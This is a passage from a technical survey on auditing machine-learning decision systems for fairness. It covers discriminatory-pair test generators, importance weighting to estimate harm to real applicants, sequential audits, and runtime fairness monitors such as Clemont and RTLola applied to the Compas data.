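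A more meaningful figure is the share of violations in a fixed set of records, which does not depend on how well a search works. Xiao and colleagues measured this share for their neural networks, using random records and then the original data:

| Dataset | Protected attribute | Violations among random records | Violations among the original records |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adult | Race | 7.1% | 16.3% |
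| Adult | Age | 10.7% | 26.9% |
| Bank | Age | 25.8% | 27.9% |
| Medical care | Sex | 7.8% | 11.7% |

The share was higher among the original records in every row, and more than twice as high for both attributes in the Adult data. Random sampling over the whole domain would therefore have understated how often these models treated realistic records unfairly.

These experiments do not measure group fairness. *Wasserstein projection distance for fairness testing of regression models* (2025) points out that generators typically report that violations exist, but not whether the gap between two groups is statistically significant. A model could favour men in half of its discriminatory pairs and women in the other half, and still select both groups at the same rate.

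Monjezi and colleagues rank pairs by severity instead of only counting them. Their tool, DICE, tries every combination of protected attributes for a person and measures how much the model's output depends on them. One of their examples has 16 combinations of sex, race and age group. If all 16 get nearly the same output, the severity is zero. If they fall into four equal groups with different outputs, it is log₂ 4 = 2 bits, and if all 16 outputs differ, it is 4 bits. On the income model, DICE generated 230,593 test cases in an hour, but only six reached the maximum of 5.3 bits, so a developer could examine those first.

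The ranking depends more on the number of different outputs than on the size of the differences. Someone who gets 16 slightly different scores ranks above someone whose application succeeds or fails depending on sex alone (only 1 bit), although the second case could easily do more harm.

### Retraining on the pairs

Engineers can reply that even an implausible failure is useful if it helps them repair the model. They usually give both records in each pair the same decision, add the pair to the training data and retrain the model.

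Xiao and colleagues tested this with neural networks, adding generated records equal to 30% of the original data. With LIMI's records, the share of violations fell by 46% among random records and by 33% among the original ones, while average accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. For race in the Adult data, violations among the original records fell from 16.3% to 8.6%. Less natural records also helped, but by less. Based on Xiao and colleagues' comparisons, NeuronFair's records reduced violations by about 15% among both random and original records, and ExpGA's reduced them by about 6% and 9%, respectively.

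Retraining on the unnatural records sometimes made group fairness worse. In the Bank data, the gap between age groups in the rate of positive decisions was 0.23 before retraining, 0.28 after retraining with ExpGA's records, and 0.21 after retraining with LIMI's. Xiao and colleagues suspect that records far from the real data distort what the model learns about real people.

In *NeuronFair* (2021), retraining reduced unfairness by 87% with NeuronFair's records and by 81% with those from Aequitas, so the choice of generator made little difference. Xiao and colleagues measured a reduction of 15% for NeuronFair, which suggests that the results depend heavily on the models and the details of retraining. The two experiments support the claim that implausible failures can help repair a model, but not any particular estimate of how much they help.

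Du and Chen also report large improvements. After retraining, the share of discriminatory cases among the generated records fell by up to 29 percentage points, while accuracy fell by up to 5.8 points. But they tested the retrained models with CausalFT, the same generator that had produced the records for retraining. A model can learn to handle the records that one generator produces and remain unfair on others, so a different generator provides a stricter test. *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* (2025) does this, using a new generator to look for discriminatory pairs in models already retrained with ADF and EIDIG.

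Retraining also requires a choice about which of the two decisions is right. If one record comes from the real data, Du and Chen keep its label and change the label of the synthetic record to match. Suppose a model rejects a real woman and accepts her synthetic male counterpart. If her label is also a rejection, this rule teaches the model to reject both. The pair is no longer discriminatory, but the woman is no better off, and men with the same record now do worse. Before retraining on such pairs, a developer should check whether the real labels are themselves the result of discrimination.

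## Weighting synthetic inputs to estimate harm to real people

A system that violates a fairness requirement on 7% of random records may treat more or less than 7% of people unfairly, because some kinds of record are common among applicants and others never occur. To estimate the rate for people from the rate on synthetic inputs, an auditor needs the *deployment distribution*, which is how often each kind of input occurs in real use.

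### How uniform sampling misleads

Suppose that 90% of the records in a domain are implausible and that the system violates the requirement on 8% of them. On the plausible 10%, the violation rate is 0.5%. An auditor who samples uniformly, so that every record in the domain has the same chance, will find a rate of about

0.9 × 8% + 0.1 × 0.5% = 7.25%

All the applicants come from the plausible part. If they are spread evenly over it, only 0.5% of them face a violation, and the audit's estimate is more than 14 times the actual rate.

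A uniform sample can also understate the violation rate among applicants. Suppose another system has a violation rate of 40% for mature students and 0.5% for everyone else. Mature students are 5% of the applicants, but their records make up only 0.01% of the domain. The rate among applicants is 0.05 × 40% + 0.95 × 0.5%, or about 2.5%. A uniform sample of 10,000 records from the domain will contain about one mature student, so the auditor will probably report 0.5%.

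Both errors occur in practice. Monjezi and colleagues warn that unrealistic counterparts can make their tool overstate discrimination. Xiao and colleagues tested neural networks that had fewer violations among random records than among real ones, so an estimate from the random records would understate discrimination.

Galhotra and colleagues, who wrote the random generator Themis, use the term "apparent discrimination" for a rate measured on only part of the domain, such as a bank's own customers. Themis can calculate this rate if the user supplies test cases or a profile of how people use the system, but it gives no confidence level because the accuracy of the result depends on the accuracy of the profile.

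### Importance weighting

*Importance weighting* corrects for the difference between the records an auditor samples and those that occur in real use. *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts* (2023) applies the method to training data and credits it to Horvitz and Thompson (1952) and Shimodaira (2000).

Let p(x) be the frequency of input x in real use and q(x) the frequency with which the auditor samples it. Let v(x) be 1 if the system violates the requirement on x, and 0 if it does not. From n sampled inputs, the auditor estimates the violation rate among real people as

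(1/n) × Σ w(xᵢ) · v(xᵢ), where w(x) = p(x) / q(x)

The estimate is right on average because the auditor draws x with frequency q(x) and multiplies v(x) by p(x) / q(x). The q(x) cancels, leaving the sum of p(x) · v(x), which is the real rate. This works only if q(x) is above zero for every input that occurs in real use, because weighting can't make up for people whose records the auditor never samples.

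In a discriminatory pair, one record gets a better decision than the other. To estimate harm, the auditor should set v(x) to 1 only if the person with record x gets the worse decision.

In the first example, every implausible record has a weight of 0, and every plausible record has a weight of 10 because it is ten times as common among applicants as in a uniform sample. Of 10,000 draws, about 9,000 are implausible, and their roughly 720 violations add nothing to the estimate. The other 1,000 draws contain about five violations, so the estimate is 5 × 10 / 10,000 = 0.5%, which is correct.

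The auditor has paid for 10,000 queries but learned about applicants from only 1,000 of them. The *effective sample size* measures this loss:

ESS = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

For 1,000 cases that each have a weight of 10, the effective sample size is (1,000 × 10)² / (1,000 × 10²) = 1,000. With five violations in those 1,000 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the real rate runs from about 0.2% to 1.2%.

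Unequal weights cost more. In the second example, a mature student's record has a weight of 5% / 0.01% = 500, while all the others have a weight of 0.95 (assuming that the other applicants are spread evenly over the rest of the domain). A uniform sample of 10,000 could turn out in these ways:

| Mature students in the sample | Chance | Estimated rate | Effective sample size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
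| None | 37% | 0.5% | 10,000 |
| One, with no violation | 22% | 0.5% | 386 |
| One, with a violation | 15% | 5.5% | 386 |
| Two or more | 26% | 0.5%, 5.5%, 10.5% or more | Below 250 |

The average over many such audits would be the correct 2.5%, but any single audit is unlikely to come close. The effective sample size is highest when the sample contains no mature students, because the remaining weights are all equal.

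*Multi-Differential Fairness Auditor for Black Box Classifiers* (2019) reports an experiment on artificial data in which importance weighting performed poorly even though the researchers knew the exact weights. The paper attributes this to the variance of the weights.

### Sampling some groups more heavily

An auditor who suspects a problem with mature students can oversample them. Suppose mature students are 5% of real applicants but half of the 1,000 queries, and each half of the queries is chosen to match the real people in that group. A mature student's record then has a weight of 0.05 / 0.5 = 0.1, and any other record has a weight of 0.95 / 0.5 = 1.9.

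The effective sample size falls to about 550, but the estimate has a smaller standard error, 0.32 percentage points compared with 0.49 for 1,000 records drawn in proportion to the applicants. The effective sample size does not depend on where the violations are, so it can fall while the estimate becomes more precise. The auditor also has 500 cases from which to estimate the rate for mature students, instead of about 50.

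The auditor needs to know q(x) to calculate any of these weights, but most test generators don't provide it. When Aequitas searches around a discriminatory record, for example, the chance that it tries a particular neighbour depends on everything it has found so far. An auditor also can't weight the comparators returned by Biewer and colleagues' search, because it keeps only the worst one for each applicant. The auditor can still count the applicants for whom this search found a violation, which gives a minimum for the share affected.

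### Where the weights come from

It is usually harder to find p(x), because nobody has a list of how often every possible record will occur. With a sample of real records, an auditor can estimate the weights by training a classifier to distinguish real records from synthetic ones. If e(x) is the classifier's estimate of the probability that x is synthetic, the weight is

w(x) = (1 − e(x)) / e(x)

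A record that looks 90% likely to be synthetic gets a weight of 0.11, and one that looks 20% likely gets a weight of 4. The auditor then divides each weight by the sum of all the weights, so the relative size of the two samples does not matter.

Tigre and Souto (2026), in *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?*, use this method to check whether consumers simulated by a language model match a company's real customers. They consider the overlap adequate if the effective sample size is more than 10% of the number of synthetic records, and advise abandoning the estimate if it is below 1%. They warn that the effective sample size can be high even when the two sets barely overlap, so they also measure how often the classifier ranks a random synthetic record as more likely to be synthetic than a random real one, and abandon the estimate if this happens more than 95% of the time.

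A classifier trained to tell real records from synthetic ones can miss the absence of a small group. If the synthetic sample lacks mature students but otherwise matches the applicants, the classifier can identify only the 5% of real records that belong to mature students. Given one real and one synthetic record, it would pick out the real one about 53% of the time, barely better than chance. The auditor should therefore also compare each group's share of the two samples.

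Tigre and Souto distinguish between simulating the wrong people and simulating the wrong answers from the right people. Weighting can correct only the first problem. An auditor who queries the real system has only that problem, because the system's decisions are not simulated. Querying a copy of the system adds the second problem.

Public statistics can provide some weights. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) uses data from the American Community Survey, which weights each person by how many people in the population they represent. Applying these weights makes the paper's fairness statistics describe California's population in 2018, within the limits of each task, rather than just the test records. The paper treats the weighted results as a check on its findings, not as a final answer for the population. A lender or university would have a further problem, because its applicants are not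 a random sample of the state.

*Data Synthesis for Testing Black-Box Machine Learning Models* (2021) describes a generator that gives the protected attribute the same frequencies in the synthetic tests as in the training data. Matching this one column is easier than matching all of them together, but if the attribute is sex, the synthetic women could still differ from real women in every other respect.

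An auditor can also train a model on real records and sample from it, so that q is close to p and the weights are close to 1. *Quantitative Auditing of AI Fairness with Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (2025) treats such data as good enough for an audit because fairness measures calculated on it differed from those on the original data by less than 0.1 on average. But an error near 0.1 would be too large for the admissions program, where the gap between women and men is 0.06 and the tolerance might be 0.05.

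Drawing more records from the model does not remove this error. With a million draws and a violation rate of 0.5%, the usual margin of error would be 0.014 percentage points, no matter how badly the model represented the applicants. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026), a review, reports that confidence intervals are severely wrong when analysts treat synthetic data as real, because the intervals leave out the uncertainty in the model that generated the data.

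The deployment distribution also changes over time. If mature students rose from 5% to 10% of applicants, the violation rate in the earlier example would rise from about 2.5% to 4.5%, even if the system stayed the same. An auditor who has separate rates for each group, rather than only the old total, can update the total as soon as the new shares are known.

### Plausibility filters and rare groups

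A *plausibility filter* removes synthetic records that look unlike real data, which amounts to giving them a weight of zero. This would solve the problem in the first example. But a filter learns what is plausible from the records it has, so it can give a person from a small group the same low plausibility as a person who could not exist.

Such filters do reject real people. *Conformalized Tree-Based Gradient Ensembles for Out-of-Distribution Detection and Plausible Recourse* (2026) examines how rejected applicants could change their records to get a better decision. It uses five detectors to check that the changed records are plausible, with a target of flagging about 5% of ordinary records. The detectors flagged between 4.4% and 7.9% of the real people in the Adult data who had the favourable outcome. At a rate of 5%, a filter would exclude about 205 of Unica's 4,096 applicants. If those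 exclusions were spread evenly, they would have little effect on an estimate. But if they included all 20 members of a small group, the audit would never test how the program treats that group.

There is evidence from related problems that filters fall more heavily on minorities:

- *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) tests a filter that protects privacy by removing training examples that a model might memorize. On images of coloured digits, it marked minority groups for removal more than majority groups. The paper calls this bias "in some sense definitional", since models memorize unusual examples more.
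- *SoK* (2026), a study of attacks on anonymized and synthetic data, describes a method that suppresses rare patterns before an organisation releases its data. The method removed the most heavily suppressed minority records, such as those of American Indians and Alaska Natives, and kept most of the majority's.

Neither filter tested for plausibility, so these results do not show how many people a plausibility filter would exclude. The same reasoning applies to plausibility filters, however, because all these methods select records for being unusual. An auditor can measure the effect directly by running the filter on real records and comparing its rejection rates across groups.

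Generative models have a similar weakness. *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* (2026) finds that language models tend to produce too many common patterns and too few rare values. Only two of the seven methods it reviewed for generating tables of data came with a fairness evaluation. A correction that helps overall can make a group's results worse. Tigre and Souto cite a study in which a correction fitted to the whole population increased the bias of the estimates for women by 58.5%.

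Small groups are also hard to study with real data. Van Breugel, Imrie and colleagues (2023), in *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?*, trained a generative model to produce extra test records for small groups. This gave better estimates of a system's performance on minorities than the real test data alone. A somewhat inaccurate synthetic sample of a group can be more useful than a handful of real cases. But their experiments measured general performance, and a search for discriminatory pairs may depend more on getting unusual combinations right.

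The review of subgroups describes a way to improve the model itself, in which the developer trains it on a large, biased dataset but weights the records to match a small, unbiased sample. An auditor who can obtain even a few hundred randomly chosen applications could use them as that sample, without needing to know anyone's group.

### What a random sample of actual inputs shows

An auditor who samples actual inputs at random doesn't need weights, because the sample already matches real use, apart from chance variation. Suppose the auditor changes the protected attribute in each of 4,096 random cases and finds no violation. If the true violation rate were r, the chance of this result would be (1 − r)⁴⁰⁹⁶. That chance falls to 5% when r is about 0.07%, so the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.07%. Dividing 3 by the number of cases gives a quick approximation of this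 upper limit.

If the 4,096 cases are all of this year's applicants, the auditor knows that the rate for this year is zero. The bound is then about future applicants and holds only if they resemble this year's. The bound also requires a conclusive test of each case. If the search can miss violations, finding none bounds only the rate of violations that the search can detect.

The bound is loose for small groups. With 20 members and no violations, the 95% upper limit on the group's violation rate is 14%. If the system treated one in ten members unfairly, a sample of 20 would still contain no violations 12% of the time. Lowering the limit to 1% would take about 300 members, or 15 years of data at 20 members a year. Synthetic records can supply the missing cases at once, but the limit will then apply to people like those in the synthetic records.

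Auditors should also be careful with software that calculates the margin of error. The formula in Themis is

z × √(p(1 − p) / r)

where p is the share of violations found, r is the number of inputs and z depends on the confidence level. If p is zero, the formula gives a margin of zero, as if the auditor had proved that there were no violations. After 1,000 inputs without a violation, the rate could still be as high as 0.3%.

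### Stopping early and choosing the next query

An auditor can check the results after each query and stop when the evidence is strong enough, instead of fixing the sample size in advance. With an ordinary statistical test, repeated checking raises the risk of a false alarm. *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) presents a test of group fairness that avoids this problem and works like a series of bets.

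The auditor starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and takes one man and one woman at a time, betting half the stake each time that the program favours men. The stake grows by half if the program accepts only the man, shrinks by half if it accepts only the woman, and otherwise stays the same. If the program selects both groups at the same rate, the auditor gains nothing on average, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. If it does reach 20, the auditor can stop and report that the program is unfair.

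The test also works when the auditor does not sample in proportion to the population. Chugg and colleagues multiply each result by its importance weight, then shrink the bets so that one heavily weighted record can't wipe out the stake. With smaller bets, the test needs more queries to detect unfairness. If the largest weight rises from 1 to 10, the paper's upper bound on the average number of queries grows more than a hundredfold.

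If the auditor can only estimate the population, the test needs a limit on how wrong the estimate might be. Suppose the estimated frequencies could be anywhere from half to twice the true ones. To be safe, the test halves the weighted results for one group and doubles them for the other. Even if the estimate is perfect, the auditor could then expect to detect unfairness only when one group's selection rate is more than four times the other's.

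Chugg and colleagues also tested a changing system by using a fair model for 400 steps and then replacing it with an unfair one. The betting test took longer to detect the unfairness than if the model had been unfair from the start, but it stayed within its limit on false alarms. A standard test corrected for repeated checking did not always do so.

*Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* uses a different test, which allows for a tolerance of 5 percentage points. After each query, it compares the best explanation of the results in which the gap is above the tolerance with the best one in which it is not. The auditor reports a violation if the first fits about 16 times better, and compliance if the second fits nearly five times better. These are the results for one neural network on each dataset, over 20 audits that saw only the decisions:

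| Data | What the audit compares | True gap | Average queries | Correct | Inconclusive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adult | Selection rates of men and women | 17 points | 191 | 100% | 0% |
| American Community Survey | Selection rates of men and women | 9 points | 2,349 | 75% | 25% |
| Adult | Selection rates among high earners only | 8 points | 2,751 | 20% | 80% |

An audit that used every available query, up to 4,000, was right every time in all three cases. Stopping early therefore saves many queries when the gap is large but may leave the auditor without an answer when the gap is close to the tolerance. Chugg and colleagues' bound follows the same pattern, at least quadrupling when the distance between the gap and the tolerance halves. All these audits drew on a fixed pool of test records, so the results apply only to that pool. An auditor still needs weights to apply them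 to applicants.

In *active* auditing, the auditor uses the answers so far to choose the next input. Chugg and colleagues' test allows this as long as the auditor knows the probability of each choice. But *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) proves that, in the worst case, every method of choosing inputs needs at least a certain number of queries. Part of the proof uses an imaginary population with many equally common kinds of comparison, in which the system may treat just one kind differently. If there are 100 kinds, missing that one leaves the auditor wrong about 1% of cases, and the only way to find it is to keep trying them. Active auditing helps most when the answers for one kind of person help predict the answers for others.

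### Guarantees for a population that may change

An auditor can instead ask how unfair the system could become if the population changed by a limited amount. *From Fragile to Certified* (Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi, 2025) considers every population within a fixed *Wasserstein distance* of the data. This distance is based on how far the records would have to move, on average, to turn one population into the other. The system passes if its group fairness gap stays within the tolerance for all these populations, so the auditor doesn't have to know which of them will occur.

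In the simplest version, each record can move only a small distance. In the earlier example, the admissions program selects 25% of women and 31% of men, a gap of 6 percentage points. Suppose that 4% of all women are just above the threshold and 3% of all men are just below it. In the worst case, small changes would push these women below the threshold and these men above it. The program would then select 21% of women and 34% of men, a gap of 13 points. With a tolerance of 10 points, the program passes on this year's data but fails the stricter requirement.

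Ehyaei and colleagues also show that a fairness measure can vary widely between samples from the same population. They trained a model once on each dataset, then repeatedly measured its fairness on random samples of 1,000 records. For the admissions program, an estimate of the gap based on 500 women and 500 men would have a margin of error of almost 6 points, about as large as the gap itself. To allow for this variation, Ehyaei and colleagues derive how large the set of populations must be, given the number of records, for the guarantee to cover the real population with high probability.

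The guarantee may be too pessimistic, because a small distance does not make a record plausible and the worst case may involve people who could not exist. The method also holds fixed the size of each group and the share of its members with a positive true outcome, such as repaying a loan, so the guarantee doesn't cover a year in which that share is much larger in one group.

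## Monitoring deployed systems with actual inputs only

A *runtime monitor* is a program that watches a system's inputs and outputs during operation and reports violations. Because it checks decisions as the system makes them, an auditor doesn't have to predict who will apply. FairnessMonitor generates a synthetic comparator for each applicant, but other monitors just read the log of decisions, without creating synthetic inputs or querying the system.

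### Comparing each applicant with earlier ones

Clemont, a monitor by Gupta and colleagues, checks individual fairness. It stores every decision the system makes and raises an alarm when a new input is similar to an earlier one but gets a different output.

Let (x₁, z₁), …, (xₙ, zₙ) be the inputs and outputs so far. The log meets the requirement if, for every pair i and j,

d(xᵢ, xⱼ) ≤ ε implies D(zᵢ, zⱼ) ≤ δ

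where d is the distance between inputs and D the distance between outputs. Two people count as similar if their records are at most ε apart, and δ is the largest output gap allowed between similar people. Gupta and colleagues call this *runtime input-output robustness*, since it also suits systems that don't judge people, such as image classifiers that should give similar pictures the same label. As a fairness contract, it sets f to δ for distances up to ε and has no limit beyond that. Two applicants slightly more than ε apart can therefore get any scores at all.

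Suppose Omar applies some weeks after Nadia, with the same record as her earlier synthetic comparator: rank 70, an average of 3.52 and a test result of 78. The input distance is the largest difference on any single feature, as in Clemont's fairness tests. The three differences are 0.06, 0.02 and 0.04, so the distance is 0.06. The program gave Nadia 0.71 and gives Omar 0.58. If ε and δ are both 0.10, Clemont raises an alarm, because the distance is within ε and the output gap of 0.13 exceeds δ. If ε is 0.05, Clemont does not compare the two, because the distance exceeds ε.

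Along with the alarm, Clemont returns every earlier applicant whose result conflicts with Omar's. All of them are real, so Unica doesn't have to ask whether a comparator could exist. But the list leaves out similar applicants who got the same result as Omar. If Nadia is the only one of 20 similar applicants whose result conflicts with his, her score is probably the outlier, but Unica would have to look up the other 19 to learn this.

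If the outputs are yes-or-no decisions, two similar applicants on opposite sides of the threshold will set off an alarm even if their scores are almost equal. Gupta and colleagues note that this can't happen unless people near the threshold apply. Some of the 4,096 applicants will almost certainly be near it, so Unica would do better to monitor the scores.

### What an alarm proves

Gupta and colleagues prove that a single violation in the log disproves robustness over the whole domain, but a clean log doesn't prove it. To prove the second part, they take a system with a clean log, pick two similar inputs that nobody has submitted, and change the system so that their outputs differ by more than δ. The log stays the same, but the system is no longer robust. The theorem assumes an infinite domain, in which such inputs always remain. The same argument works for the admissions program's 20 million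 inputs, since this year's applicants use very few of them.

The proof also assumes that the system stays the same throughout. If the university retrains the program after scoring Nadia but before scoring Omar, their scores come from two different programs, and the alarm doesn't show that either one lacks robustness. The university has still treated two similar applicants differently, which may be what matters to Omar.

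Once a log contains a pair that violates the fairness condition, no later decision can remove the violation, so the log as a whole will always fail after the first alarm. The share of applicants who set off an alarm is more informative, and Gupta and colleagues report this figure.

### Searching a growing log

The simplest way to find similar applicants is to compare each new record with every earlier one. For 4,096 applicants, this takes 8.4 million comparisons in total, which a laptop can do in seconds. For 10 million decisions, it takes about 50 trillion.

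Computer scientists call the task a fixed-radius nearest-neighbour search, and the usual way to speed it up is an index. A k-d tree, for example, divides the records into two halves by the value of one feature, divides each half again by another feature, and so on, so that a search can skip most of the branches. But most such indexes are for a fixed set of records, and rebuilding one after every applicant would waste the time it saves. Gupta and colleagues solve this with two memories:

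1. The monitor compares the new record one by one with everything in the short-term memory, which holds the latest records.
2. It uses the index to search the long-term memory, which holds all the others.
3. It reports the conflicts from both searches and adds the new record to the short-term memory.
4. When the short-term memory reaches a set size, the monitor moves its contents to the long-term memory and rebuilds the index.

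The monitor spends too much time rebuilding the index if that size is small, and too much time making comparisons one by one if it is large.

Clemont also has a method that needs no rebuilding. It cuts each numerical feature into intervals of width ε, which divides the domain into boxes. If ε is one year of age, everybody who is 34 falls in the same interval. Two records in the same box are always similar, and records in boxes that don't touch are never similar. Clemont has to compare individual records only when an earlier applicant's record is in an adjacent box.

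### Tests of Clemont

For the fairness tests, Gupta and colleagues used neural networks by Ruoss and colleagues and by Khedr and Shoukry, some with ordinary training and some with training for fairness. They fed each network the records of a standard dataset one after another, as if the people were applying in turn. The table shows the share of people who set off an alarm, with ε at 0.16:

| Dataset | Records | Ruoss: ordinary | Ruoss: fairness-trained | Khedr and Shoukry: ordinary | Khedr and Shoukry: fairness-trained |
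| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| German Credit | 1,000 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| Adult | 48,800 | 0.1% | 0.0% | 23.2% | 2.5% |
| Compas | 6,200 | 1.8% | 0.2% | 55.4% | 40.6% |

Training for fairness lowered the rate wherever it was above zero, but 40.6% is still very high for a network trained this way. The records describe real people, but none of these networks was ever used to make decisions about them, so the percentages show what would have happened rather than harm that occurred.

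The rates for different datasets aren't comparable. Someone late in the Adult sequence has more than 40,000 earlier people to conflict with, while nobody in German Credit has more than 999. A low rate can also mean that few people had similar predecessors. In the Adult data, at least 23.2% of people must have had one, because Khedr and Shoukry's network set off alarms for that many. The 0.1% for Ruoss and colleagues' network on the same data therefore probably reflects its decisions rather than a lack of similar predecessors. For German Credit, the results show only that at least 2.9% had a similar predecessor, so the zeros there are weak evidence.

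On these three datasets, comparing records one by one took less than a millisecond per person and was about as fast as the best index, or faster. To test longer logs, Gupta and colleagues used 10.5 million records from a physics dataset, with 12 or 24 features each. They made up the outputs, so this test measured only speed. The box method was fastest with few features and a large ε.

The largest system monitored with Clemont was an image classifier with 366 million parameters, far beyond the size at which formal verifiers usually fail. Clemont uses only a model's inputs and outputs, so it is affected by the size of the inputs but not the size of the model. For another classifier, whose images had 150,500 values each, a search took about a quarter of a second per image, and the monitor needed 64 gigabytes of memory for 10,000 images.

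Gupta and colleagues deliberately corrupted some of the images before feeding them to the classifiers. The image tests therefore show that Clemont can find violations, but not how often they would occur in ordinary use.

One result from the image tests also matters for people. In some of these tests, a second model judged which pictures had similar content, and the share of alarms usually fell as the corruption became more severe. Gupta and colleagues suspect that the corrupted pictures had become too different from the originals to count as similar. If so, alarms became rarer because the monitor had fewer pairs to compare, even if the classifiers were making more mistakes.

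### Applicants with nobody to compare

Suppose two random applicants have a one-in-a-million chance of being close. That is roughly right for the admissions program if the applicants are spread evenly over the domain and "close" means at most two places apart in the ranking, at most 0.02 apart in grades, and equal in the test. The 4,096 applicants form 8.4 million pairs, so about eight pairs will be close. But any one applicant is paired with only 4,095 others, so they have a 0.4% chance of having a close neighbour.

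The eight pairs involve 16 people at most. However unfairly the program scored the other 4,080, Clemont would raise no alarm. A longer log helps, but slowly:

| Log | Applicants | Close pairs expected | Chance that an applicant has a close neighbour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 year | 4,096 | 8 | 0.4% |
| 10 years | 40,960 | 839 | 4% |
| 100 years | 409,600 | 83,886 | 34% |

The number of alarms could therefore seem reassuring even when nearly every applicant goes unchecked. Biewer and colleagues allow synthetic comparators for the same reason.

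Real applicants cluster, so many would have better odds than this. In the Compas dataset, more than half of the people had a close predecessor. But if the members of a group mostly attend different universities from everybody else, they might have few close neighbours outside the group, and a program could then mark down the whole group without producing a conflicting pair.

Unica could raise ε. If "close" meant within 25 places, 0.20 grade points and five marks, each applicant would have about four close neighbours on average. But some of those neighbours would deserve noticeably different scores, so she would have to raise δ as well or deal with many false alarms.

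A better precaution is to count the applicants who had at least one close neighbour and report that number next to the alarms. A log of 4,096 applicants with no violations may include only 16 who could be compared with anyone.

### Running totals for groups

A monitor for group fairness needs much less memory because, as Gupta and colleagues point out, it can discard past decisions and keep only a few statistics. For demographic parity, it needs four totals: the number of women who have applied, the number of women accepted, and the same two numbers for men. It updates these totals with each decision. Every applicant counts toward a group's acceptance rate, so the monitor does not have to find similar applicants to compare.

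The totals give the exact gap between past selection rates. To say anything about the program's underlying tendency, the monitor needs an error bound. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, give two for a rate that stays fixed. After t applicants from a group, the true rate is within

√(ln(2/α) / 2t)

of the observed one with probability 1 − α. This is a *pointwise* guarantee, which holds at any one moment. Over a long enough run, such a monitor will almost surely be wrong at some point. A *uniform* guarantee means that, with probability 1 − α, the monitor is never wrong at all. It needs a wider margin:

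√(1.1 × (2 ln(π ln t / √6) + ln(2/α)) / t)

In the earlier example, the program selected 25% of 1,296 women and 31% of 2,800 men. With α at 2.5% for each group, both rates are within their margins with a probability of at least 95%:

| Guarantee | Margin for women | Margin for men | Gap between the groups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pointwise | 4.1 points | 2.8 points | 6 ± 6.9 points |
| Uniform | 8.7 points | 6.0 points | 6 ± 14.6 points |

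Neither result rules out a gap of zero. The usual approximate formula for comparing two rates does, with a margin of 2.9 points. The monitor's margins are wider because they hold for any number of applicants and because adding the two groups' margins allows for the worst error in both groups at once. If the observed gap stayed at 6 points, the monitor would need about 5,400 applicants to establish a difference with the pointwise margin and about 25,500, more than six years' worth, with the uniform one. An auditor who looks once a year can use the pointwise margin, but an alarm that can go off after any applicant needs the uniform margin or a test such as Chugg and colleagues' betting test, which gives the same protection against repeated checking.

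### Systems that change

*Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) extends these bounds to systems that move between states, where the chance of each next state depends only on the current one. An example is a bank that handles applicants with different credit scores in turn. The monitors took less than a millisecond to update after each event. If part of the state is hidden, such as the credit scores, the method requires that the system has already settled into a stable long-run pattern and that there is a limit on how long its starting state affects later ones.

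If these assumptions are false, a monitor's estimate can be far off. Suppose, to adapt an example from Cano and colleagues, that a program accepts 90% of women in one mode and 10% in another, and rarely switches between them. In the long run it accepts half of them. A monitor designed for a fixed rate would report, with high confidence, a rate near 90% or 10%, depending on when it started.

Suppose the program picks a mode at random on its first day and never switches. Averaged over all possible outcomes, it still accepts half of the women, but each university that runs it would see it accept either 90% or 10% of them. Henzinger and colleagues therefore define fairness by the sequence of events that actually occurs, not by an average over possible ones. This resembles Biewer and colleagues' preference for actual applicants, but applied to whole histories.

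No monitor can predict a system's long-run rate if nothing limits how the system may change. Cano and colleagues show this with a process that always produces the same result while it is monitored, but might switch permanently to the opposite result at any time afterwards.

A running total also reacts slowly. Suppose a program has treated 10,000 women and 10,000 men equally when a faulty update opens a gap of 20 points. If the alarm threshold is 10 points, another 10,000 women and 10,000 men will apply before the overall gap reaches it. A monitor that counts only the latest 1,000 of each would reach the threshold after about 500 of each. But because it counts fewer people, its rates vary more by chance and cause more false alarms.

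### RTLola and the Compas data

Auditors can specify what a monitor should count in RTLola, a language that engineers have also used to monitor drones and computer networks. The monitor treats the log as a stream of events, calculates new streams from it and raises an alarm when a condition becomes true. In *Stream-Based Monitoring of Algorithmic Fairness*, Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues used RTLola to monitor group fairness.

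They had to prevent false alarms at the start. If a company rejects its first female applicant and hires its first male one, the gap in hiring rates is 100 points. Their monitor therefore starts with a number of imaginary applicants in each group:

estimated rate = (people accepted + γκ) / (people who applied + κ)

where κ is the number of imaginary applicants and γ is the share of them accepted. With κ at 24 and γ at 0.5, the first woman's rejection gives a rate of 12/25 = 48%, the first man's acceptance gives 13/25 = 52%, and the gap is only 4 points.

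With these settings and a threshold of 10 points, they simulated two companies. One hired 50% of women and 50% of men and set off no alarms. The other hired 20% of women and 50% of men and set off constant alarms from about the 85th time step.

The imaginary applicants can also hide real unfairness towards a small group. Suppose a program accepts four of a group's 20 members and 50% of the many other applicants. With κ at 24, the group's estimated acceptance rate is 36%, and the 14-point gap sets off the alarm. With κ at 100, the estimate is 45%, and the 5-point gap doesn't.

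Baumeister and colleagues set κ to 100 for their test on real data. They used scores from Compas, a tool that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had collected the scores for defendants in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. The researchers replayed the records in order and checked *equalized odds*, which compares the tool's error rates across groups. One of these rates is, among people who did not reoffend, the share with a high-risk score. The threshold was again 10 points.

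The monitor produced no results for the first two years, because Compas predicts reoffending within two years and nobody can confirm that a high-risk score was wrong until that period ends. It then detected a gap between African-American and European-American defendants in less than a month, and the gap stayed well above the threshold. Baumeister and colleagues consider the two-year wait acceptable because courts use such tools for a long time. But the county had already screened everyone in the dataset before the first alarm.

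### FairMon and moderation on Google Play

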